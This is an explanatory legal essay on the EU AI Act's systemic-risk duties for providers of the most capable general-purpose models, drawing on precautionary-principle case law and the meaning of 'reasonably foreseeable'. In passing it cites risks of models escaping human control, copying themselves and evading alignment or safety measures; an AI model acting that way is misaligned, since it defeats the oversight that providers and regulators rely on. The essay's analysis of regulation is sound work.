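# Scientific uncertainty and reasonable foreseeability in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties for general-purpose AI models

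## What must providers of the most capable AI models do under the AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. Most of it regulates AI according to how people use it. *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission (the EU's executive body), sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on sensitive uses, like sifting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, and light duties or none on the rest.

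A large language model fits that scheme badly because it has no single use. The same model may write software for one customer and summarise medical notes for another, and the company that trained it often cannot know what other firms will build on it. Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) places duties directly on the makers of such models, and further duties on the makers of the most capable ones.

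### Models, providers and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI "system" that contains it, such as a chatbot. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, whether free or for a fee.

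Models still in research or prototyping fall outside the definition until they reach the market. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights are exempt, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

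Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the models present systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the articles and their recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), has the full text.

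The extra duties depend on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises whenever the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

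The Act singles out these models because, according to recitals 110 and 111, systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities and grow with a model's reach. A more capable model can do more damage, whether by accident or through misuse, and a flaw in a widely used model turns up in every product built on it. The examples in recital 110 range from help with weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and threats to democratic processes. The legislators also acknowledged in recital 111 that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release than before, so they knew they were asking for judgements on incomplete information.

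Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which is the line of companies that build on a model and pass it on to users.

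The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable" means that a harm can count before anyone has suffered it. Article 3 does not define "reasonably foreseeable".

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The definition gives no formula for combining the two and sets no minimum for either. A remote chance of a catastrophe can therefore be a risk in the legal sense, and so can a near-certainty of a much smaller harm, though the smaller harm would count as systemic only if it had the scale that Article 3(65) requires.

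### The four duties in Article 55

A provider whose model falls into the top group must notify the Commission within two weeks. After that, Article 55(1) adds four duties to the basic ones:

1. Evaluate the model. The provider must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under recital 114 this should happen above all before the model first reaches the market, with outside testers where appropriate.
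2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. The risks may come from developing the model, from releasing it or from people using it. Recital 114 describes this as continuous work over the model's whole life, including monitoring after release.
3. Track, document and report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
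4. Secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get round safety measures. Much of this comes down to guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who holds a copy to run it.

The third duty differs from the others in when it starts to matter. A "serious incident", under Article 3(49), is an event that has already led, directly or indirectly, to one of a few listed results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Evidence is not much of a puzzle there, at least in principle. Something happened, and the provider has to find out what and report it. (Proving that the model caused it may still be hard.)

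The other three duties apply even if a model has never hurt anyone. The second, which is the widest, covers "possible" systemic risks that "may" stem from the model, and the definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harms as well as actual ones. On the wording alone, a provider cannot answer the Commission by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. But the wording doesn't specify how good the grounds for a suspicion must be before the provider has to act on it, or how much testing is enough to set it aside.

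### The AI Office, the scientific panel and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these models. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities supervise compliance with many other parts of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, restates this.

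The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Its most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the Office about a particular model. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model that the computation presumption does not cover.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary and turns the Act's briefly stated duties into detailed steps. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for providers of models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory writes a risk-management framework, identifies and analyses its model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report before release.

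Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies until a harmonised European standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Unlike signing the Code, following such a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start from the assumption that the provider complies with the law. In 2026, the legislators confirmed in recital 41 of the amending law that codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

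A provider may stay out of the Code, but it still owes all four duties, and Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, it must design its own methods for finding and judging risks and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. A signatory must also produce evidence, but it starts from a procedure the Commission already knows, whereas a provider outside the Code can be questioned on both its methods and its results.

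### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's updated copy of *Article 113*, which sets those dates, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models began to apply later. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models, restricting their market access and imposing fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

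Providers already had to comply during the year in between, and most of the relevant ones had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site. They faced no penalty from the Commission if they fell short during that year. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

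The EU amended the Act just before the enforcement powers began. The amending law, usually known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus is best known for delaying the main duties for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but it did not postpone the systemic-risk duties.

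The Omnibus changed only one provision of Chapter V. Point 21 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces Article 56(6), on the assessment of codes of practice. Under the old version, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by a formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new version, the Commission assesses the code itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and no longer has the power to approve it by a formal act.

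This changes little for providers. The definition of systemic risk, the four duties and the rule for companies that don't sign the Code are unchanged. The Commission has lost one way of giving the Code wider legal force. Under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change, the Commission may still adopt its own common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

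### Managing harms that have no track record

People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do when they use decades of house fires to price fire cover. A provider that must estimate how likely its new model is to help someone make a chemical weapon, or to escape human control, has few or no past cases to count. Records from older models are of limited help, because a model in the most capable group can do things that most earlier models could not.

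Under the Act, the provider is expected to evaluate the model before release and cannot wait for a track record to build up first. According to the legislators, people know less at that stage about what the model can do than they will later.

Harm need not be "actual" to fall under such a duty, but its foreseeability must be "reasonable". A provider therefore cannot ignore a risk until somebody has been harmed, since the duty is meant to prevent catastrophes, including the first. Nor do "possible" risks include everything an engineer can imagine, because no amount of testing could then discharge the duty. These limits leave a lot of room, and what a provider must do within them depends on how much evidence the law requires at each step and on whether the provider, the Commission or the scientific panel has to supply it.

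## What counts as precaution in EU law?

Under the precautionary principle in EU law, public authorities may take protective measures before a risk is fully proven. The EU treaties name the principle only once, in the part on the environment, and do not define it. Judges extended it to human health, notably during the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef, although scientists were still unsure how dangerous the beef was to people.

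The leading cases on the precautionary principle concern farm products rather than software. They are still relevant because a recital in the Code of Practice invokes the principle, and because the judges had to decide a question the AI Act leaves open, namely how strong the grounds for suspecting a risk must be before the law allows someone to act on that suspicion.

### The Commission's guidelines

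The fullest official account of precaution is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which is non-binding guidance. Member states had asked for clear guidelines the year before, and one of the Commission's stated aims was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

The precautionary principle can be invoked only after someone has identified potentially dangerous effects of a product, process or phenomenon and scientists have evaluated the risk. They must have found that the data do not allow them to determine the risk with sufficient certainty, and their evaluation must still leave "reasonable grounds for concern".

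The scientific evaluation therefore comes first and should be as complete as possible. It has four steps: identify the hazard, work out how severe its effects are and how they vary with the dose, estimate how many people it reaches, and combine these findings into an estimate of probability and severity. The Commission expects an honest attempt at all four and a description of the gaps. Officials may still act if the attempt fails, and they may not use the lack of a proven causal link or a probability figure to justify doing nothing. They should also consider minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible and have a recognised reputation.

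The European Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists apply to their own data. When toxicologists set a safe daily dose, they include a safety factor because people differ from laboratory animals and from one another. This is part of assessing the risk. Officials apply the precautionary principle afterwards, when they decide what to do about a risk that the scientists could not determine with confidence. The Commission calls this decision "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Officials can legitimately choose to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

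If officials do act, the Commission sets six conditions:

- The measure must be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but officials should consider milder measures that would protect people equally well.
- It must not discriminate, which means treating comparable situations alike.
- It must be consistent with measures in similar fields where the data are complete.
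- Officials must examine the costs and benefits both of acting and of not acting. Public health weighs more than economic considerations.
- They must review the measure as the science develops. It is provisional, but it lasts as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so it need not have an end date.
- The measure may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

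The last condition does not generally require producers to prove that their products are safe. For products such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, EU legislators require approval before sale, and the law treats the product as dangerous until the business shows otherwise. Without such a procedure, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission accepts that a precautionary measure can shift this burden to the producer in a particular case, but refuses to make that a general rule.

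### Pfizer and the line between unproven and hypothetical risks

The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, largely confirmed these guidelines in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). For about thirty years, farmers had added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make chickens, pigs and calves grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer. Doctors did not give virginiamycin to people, but they had two related medicines, one of which was a possible last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to the standard drug.

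In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin as a feed additive over concern that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to it, the resistance would pass to bacteria in people, and the related human medicines would stop working. Both sides agreed that nobody had proved the transfer to people or the resulting resistance at the time.

Denmark had banned the additive in January of that year. Its state veterinary laboratory reported a resistance gene in bacteria from animals and noted that researchers had found the same gene in bacteria from hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. It conceded that Denmark faced no serious risk yet, because Danish doctors did not use this family of drugs. Pfizer replied that the data were too limited to assess any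 risk properly.

The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which mostly agreed with Pfizer. In July 1998 SCAN found no new evidence that resistance passed from animals to people, and said that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It shared the general concern about resistance genes building up in livestock, but thought a full assessment impossible without measurements of how much resistance was transferred. SCAN was firmly convinced that no harm would occur in the time such an assessment would take.

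Denmark then produced a new study on the transfer of the resistance gene between strains of a bacterium in the guts of live rats. SCAN answered in one sentence that the study added no new information. The Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics the following month.

Pfizer challenged a ban on antibiotic additives in court and lost. It argued that the EU institutions had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and put political expediency before science, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

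The court set two limits, which are the most useful part of the judgment for later cases. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) quotes them at length. An authority does not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", since a principle meant to prevent harm would be pointless if officials had to wait for the harm. But it may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the risk, even if nobody has fully demonstrated it. There must be some probability of harm, but the court gave no figure and left authorities to decide how much risk is too much.

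Precaution against virginiamycin was permitted even though nobody had observed the whole chain and no patient was known to have come to harm from it, because researchers had evidence for several of the links: resistance in treated animals, the same gene in hospital infections, and the work on transfer in a living gut. An unproven risk seems to differ from a hypothetical one roughly in that scientists have evidence for parts of the route to harm, even if they cannot yet follow the whole route.

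The court also took the severity of the harm into account. It described antibiotic resistance as "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", which made it reasonable to protect drugs that doctors still rarely used.

The court held that a scientific committee such as SCAN advises but does not decide, because its members have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. An authority that departs from the committee's advice must still give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The court found that the Council had met this standard, partly by relying on material in SCAN's own opinion. It also found that SCAN's one-sentence dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion, because it contained no reasoning.

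On the same day the court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, on which SCAN had given no opinion. Knowledge about other antibiotics of the same class was enough to justify the ban. Authorities can therefore rely on evidence from related products when nobody has studied the product they are regulating.

As Segnana points out, the court was strict about procedure and lenient about conclusions. The institutions had to obtain good scientific advice and deal with it properly, but after that the court would overturn their decision only for a manifest error. Segnana thinks this is right, because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. This deference makes *Pfizer* mainly a ruling on what authorities are allowed to do. If the Council had followed SCAN and left virginiamycin on the market, the court would probably have upheld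 that decision too.

### How little evidence can be enough

*Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how far this deference can go. Fenarimol, a fungicide, had done well in its scientific assessment, and the Commission at first favoured approving it for ten years. After several member states worried that it might disrupt hormones, the Commission cut the period to 18 months and excluded the main uses, such as vines and apples. Gowan, the company seeking approval, complained that it was being asked to prove that there was no risk at all.

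The court applied a two-step test. Authorities must first identify the potentially harmful effects and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data available. If the results are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm remains likely should the risk materialise, they may restrict the product. The court found that the concerns about fenarimol were not "purely hypothetical", citing evidence from member states, studies of hormone-disrupting substances, and the fact that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had not yet finished its guidelines for testing such effects. Immature test methods therefore helped justify the restriction, even though the company had passed the best tests then available.

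The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticises the court for accepting the Commission's reliance on precaution without asking whether its analysis was sound. The criticism is partly justified, because the court said little about how strongly the general studies bore on fenarimol itself, although an expert committee had found that reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to people. After *Gowan*, an authority still needs some scientific support for its concern, but may not need much.

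### Three strengths of the principle

People who argue about precaution often have different principles in mind. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, distinguishes three versions in *Precaution in a Multirisk World* (2002).

In the weakest version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government may still wait for other reasons, such as cost.

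In the middle version, uncertainty justifies action, so an authority may restrict something because it might be dangerous, even if nobody has shown that it is. *Pfizer* and *Gowan* follow this version but require the suspicion to have scientific support.

Under the strongest version of precaution, uncertainty puts the burden of proof on the producer, who must show that a product is safe enough before it can go on the market. EU law imposes this burden where legislators require prior approval, but the precautionary principle alone does not.

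This strongest version requires more than a duty to produce evidence. A law can make a company test its product and hand over the results, yet let the company sell the product if the results are inconclusive. A duty to produce evidence reverses the burden of proof only if inconclusive evidence counts against the company.

### Setting a threshold

None of this establishes how probable a harm must be before it makes sense for an official to act. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) why science alone cannot determine this probability. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner's example was that we want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison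 than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk". It can be turned into a simple rule. Let C be the cost of acting when the danger turns out not to be real, L the loss from failing to act when it is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Not acting risks an expected loss of p × L. Acting is better when the expected loss is the larger of the two, which happens when

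p > C / (C + L).

If a needless restriction would cost €10 million and a wrongful failure to restrict would cost €190 million (L = 19C), the threshold for restricting is a probability of 10 / 200, or 5%. At that probability, both options have an expected cost of €9.5 million. An official who restricts at 6% is right to do so, even though the restriction will usually prove needless. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%.

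The formula assumes that L is the loss the measure would prevent. If a restriction would stop only part of the harm, L shrinks, and at L = 9C the threshold doubles to 10%. The formula also assumes that someone can estimate p, which is difficult when a harm has no track record. As L becomes enormous, the threshold approaches zero, so a sufficiently terrible scenario would justify almost any measure. The rule in *Pfizer* prevents this, at least in law, because a purely hypothetical risk cannot support a precautionary measure, however bad the imagined outcome.

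It is hard to keep values out of the science by having scientists report p and officials choose the threshold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed much the same division of labour in the 1950s, and the Commission's separation of scientific assessment from political decision resembles it. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) explains the difficulty using research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. How they classified the borderline slides affected how dangerous dioxin appeared, before any official saw a probability.

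In practice, caution can be counted twice. The European Commission warned that piling up worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk. If scientists raise an estimate from 2% to 6% to be on the safe side, and officials then apply a 5% threshold that already reflects how bad the harm would be, the officials will act even though the best estimate was below their threshold. Assessors can avoid this by stating their best estimate and their allowance for uncertainty separately.

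### Can precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as close to a truism, but rejects the strong version, which demands action against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, because regulation creates risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves other patients without a treatment that might have saved them. A principle that forbids every possible danger would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

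The objection fits virginiamycin quite well, since antibiotics in feed were also said to prevent some animal diseases. It applies to AI too, because keeping a model off the market to prevent cyberattacks also keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the contradiction arises only if the principle is left vague. A usable version must specify what kind of harm matters, how much evidence of it is enough, and which precaution follows. Steel also requires that a version that recommends a measure not recommend against it under the same standards of harm and evidence. If several measures pass this test, Steel says to choose the least costly one that works.

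A version of the precautionary principle that calls for action against scientifically supported threats of irreversible damage to human medicine can support the ban on virginiamycin without also forbidding it merely because some pigs may fall ill. If the ban posed an equally well-supported threat to human medicine, this version would fail Steel's test, and officials would need a more discriminating one.

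I think Steel's reply works against the charge that precaution is bound to contradict itself.

It protects less against an official who already wants a particular ban and picks the kind of harm and the level of evidence that would lead to it. Legislators can limit this risk by fixing both in advance.

### Four questions to ask of any duty

A rule can be strict in one respect and lax in another, so calling it "precautionary" is not very informative without the details. One can identify them by asking four questions, and the virginiamycin ban illustrates possible answers.

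1. How much evidence triggers the duty or power? For virginiamycin, partial evidence of a route to serious harm was enough, against the advice of the EU's own scientific committee.
2. Who must supply the evidence, and who loses if it is missing? Denmark and Sweden made the scientific case for a ban. Pfizer then lost its market although the evidence was inconclusive.
3. What happens meanwhile? Virginiamycin stayed on sale in much of the EU while SCAN considered the Danish evidence. Once the Council had acted, the position was reversed. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union records that a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, because the possible consequences for public health were so serious.
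4. Does anyone revise the measure as knowledge grows? The Council required the Commission to re-examine the ban before 31 December 2000, using new research and the results of a programme to monitor resistance in animals. The companies that sold the additives had to help develop that programme.

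## When is a harm "reasonably foreseeable"?

The AI Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Until the Court of Justice rules on the phrase, providers have to work out its meaning from the grammar of the Act's definition of systemic risk, the recitals and similar wording elsewhere in EU law.

### What the phrase applies to

Under Article 3(65), a risk can have the necessary impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through their negative effects. Grammatically, "actual or reasonably foreseeable" qualifies only the negative effects.

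Read very literally, this goes too far, because it would make a widely used model's provider responsible for risks whose effects nobody can yet describe. A systemic risk is still a risk, and nobody can judge the probability or severity of a harm they can't name. However, wide reach can turn a rare harm into a large one. If bad advice from a model injures one user in a million, a model with 300 million users injures 300 people.

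Recital 110 gives some help with the other route. A recital cannot override an article, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear articles. The recital, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, repeats the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" and applies it to major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. It then lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", including models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Although self-copying models had never caused large-scale harm when the legislators adopted this text in 2024, a provider would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a danger the recital lists. It could still argue that its own model does not pose that danger.

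### Does "possible" widen the duty?

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear what that means in practice (CSET, 2025).

"Possible" is better read as describing what a provider knows at the start than as meaning "conceivable" or adding nothing. Nobody can tell whether a model poses a systemic risk until someone has assessed it, so the duty has to cover candidate risks, much as a doctor tests for possible pneumonia before making a diagnosis. If "possible" meant "conceivable", the duty would be far wider than the definition and "reasonably" would have no effect. If it added nothing, the legislators would have included a word for no reason, which courts are slow to assume.

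Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories first list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", then analyse them, and finally identify which are systemic.

A weakness of this reading is that Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" risks, which, read literally, includes mitigating risks that are merely possible. This probably matters only for risks that the assessment leaves unresolved, because a provider with good grounds for dismissing a risk has nothing left to mitigate. Inconclusive test results do not give a provider such grounds.

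### Similar wording in other rules

EU legislators have used several versions of the phrase:

| Provision | Wording or test | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Use of an AI system outside its intended purpose |
| AI Act, Article 9 | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | What providers of high-risk AI systems must identify |
| AI Act, Article 5(1a), added in 2026 | "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Bans on certain systems that generate sexual images |
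| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | What very large online platforms must assess |
| Directive 2024/2853 on product liability | Whether existing knowledge allowed discovery of the defect | A manufacturer's defence after a product has done harm |

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include use that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Rule-breaking can therefore be foreseeable, and a provider cannot ignore it just because the terms of use forbid it. The definition covers AI systems with an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have in the same sense. Still, it would be strange if "reasonably foreseeable" excluded misuse in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk.

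In 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The word "reproducible" suggests that a harm can be reasonably foreseeable before anyone can reproduce it. This is only a hint, because the legislators wrote the ban two years after the definition and may have wanted more evidence for a ban than for a duty to assess.

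The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, omits "reasonably" before "foreseeable", so on paper a platform must consider more remote risks than a model provider. In practice the gap is probably small, because Article 34 requires platforms to identify risks "diligently" and to keep the assessment proportionate, which imposes a similar limit. The two laws also overlap when a company embeds an AI system in a very large platform. Under recital 32 of the 2026 amendments, the platform's own risk assessment is then the starting point for assessing that system, so it would be awkward if the same danger counted as foreseeable for the platform but not for the model it uses.

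Lawyers have argued about foreseeability longest in product liability. Under a 1985 directive, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Britain's version of this defence depended on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The Commission sued, arguing that this test was too lenient on manufacturers.

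In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply their law wrongly. But the court held that manufacturers are judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever is customary in their industry. To explain what "accessible" means, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in a local Chinese-language journal, which nobody could expect a European manufacturer to have read.

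Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers software, including AI. It keeps the defence, although member states may remove it for some products. As before, the defence does not depend on what the particular manufacturer knew.

That standard is probably a little too strict for Article 55. Liability law determines who pays after an accident, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault, whereas Article 55 governs providers' conduct and the Commission can fine them for breaching it. The word "reasonably" leaves room for a competent provider to miss an obscure finding.

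### Foreseeable by whom?

Foreseeability could be judged by what a competent expert in the provider's position would have foreseen, or by what the provider's own staff actually foresaw. The second test would reward ignorance, since a company without safety researchers would foresee very little.

European negligence law favours an expert standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, quote the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars that judge conduct partly by "the expertise to be expected of a person carrying it on". For the most capable models, that means the expertise of people who build and test such models, which is well beyond that of an ordinary software engineer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also warn that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in whichever way lowers their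 costs, which is another reason not to rely on a provider's own view of what it could foresee.

A provider should be held to at least the outside expert's knowledge. It also has information that no outsider has, such as unpublished test results. If those tests revealed a danger, the danger was foreseeable for that provider even if the rest of the field did not know about it.

### How hard must a provider look?

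Even an expert cannot search for risks indefinitely. The two scholars wrote about Article 9 while the Act was still a draft, and focused mainly on how far companies must reduce risks. They preferred the European Parliament's language of reasonableness to the Commission's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", which gave companies no principled way to decide when they had done enough. In common-law negligence, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Judges rarely calculate these factors exactly, but they try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the danger and the effort to prevent it.

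A more recent article on the final Act, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, connects "reasonably foreseeable misuse" with precaution, proportionality and the safety-engineering principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this approach, a provider must make more effort when the possible harm is severe.

The same reasoning applies to the search itself. Suppose a testing programme costs €2 million and has a 1% chance of revealing a flaw whose repair would prevent €500 million of damage. Its expected benefit is €5 million, so a reasonable provider would run it, even if most of the damage would fall on other people. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected benefit drops to €500,000 and the provider may skip it. But nobody knows these figures before searching. For a harm without precedent, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is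 enough here to reverse the decision.

Measure 3.1 of the Code reduces the guesswork for signatories by suggesting ways to research a risk, including literature reviews, searches of incident databases, forecasts of general trends and analyses of what rival models can do. The breadth and depth of the research depend on the risk. A provider that had done none of it would have little credibility if it later called a harm unforeseeable.

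### Foreseeable when?

Providers must repeatedly judge whether a harm is foreseeable, using what is known at the time. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office expects to begin talking to providers early in a model's development. The duty to judge foreseeability continues after release. If a harm that nobody could foresee in January becomes foreseeable in June, the provider must deal with it from then on, although it did nothing wrong in January.

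Foresight also covers models and uses that do not exist yet. A recital on the precautionary principle in the European Commission's Code calls on signatories to extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. Signatories also divide risks into tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by capabilities. They must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions.

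Regulators often ask whether a harm was foreseeable only after it has happened. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more predictable than people who did not. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Officials investigating an AI disaster could easily make the same mistake. A dated record of what the provider searched for, found and dismissed would help them avoid it.

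### How probable must the harm be?

Foreseeability is different from likelihood. Jet engines rarely fail in flight, but every aircraft maker can foresee that some will. A harm can also be likely without being foreseeable. When companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators around 1930, growing emissions were bound to damage the ozone layer, but nobody knew the chemistry. The damage became foreseeable in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy ozone.

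The drafting history of Article 9 supports distinguishing foreseeable risks from likely ones. The Council wanted to limit risk management for high-risk systems to the risks "most likely to occur", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought perhaps too narrow. The final Act uses the Parliament's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" instead, so a provider of a high-risk system cannot ignore a foreseeable danger just because it is improbable. The legislators probably did not want a laxer rule for the most capable general-purpose models.

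A low probability still matters when the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. There must also be some minimum probability, because "reasonably" presumably excludes the purely hypothetical risks that EU judges reject as grounds for precaution. The Act gives no figure for this minimum.

Anyone setting a probability threshold for foreseeability would have to specify whether it applies to one model or to all of them. Suppose each of 30 advanced models has an independent 1% chance of enabling the same disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Article 3(65) concerns the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models", in the plural. A provider should therefore not call a harm unforeseeable merely because its own model is unlikely to cause it.

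### In how much detail?

Someone can be liable for an accident even if they could not have foreseen its exact course. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that this type of harm was foreseeable, since a child might burn himself on a lamp.

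It is hard to decide how broadly to define the "type". Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different in type and rejected his claim.

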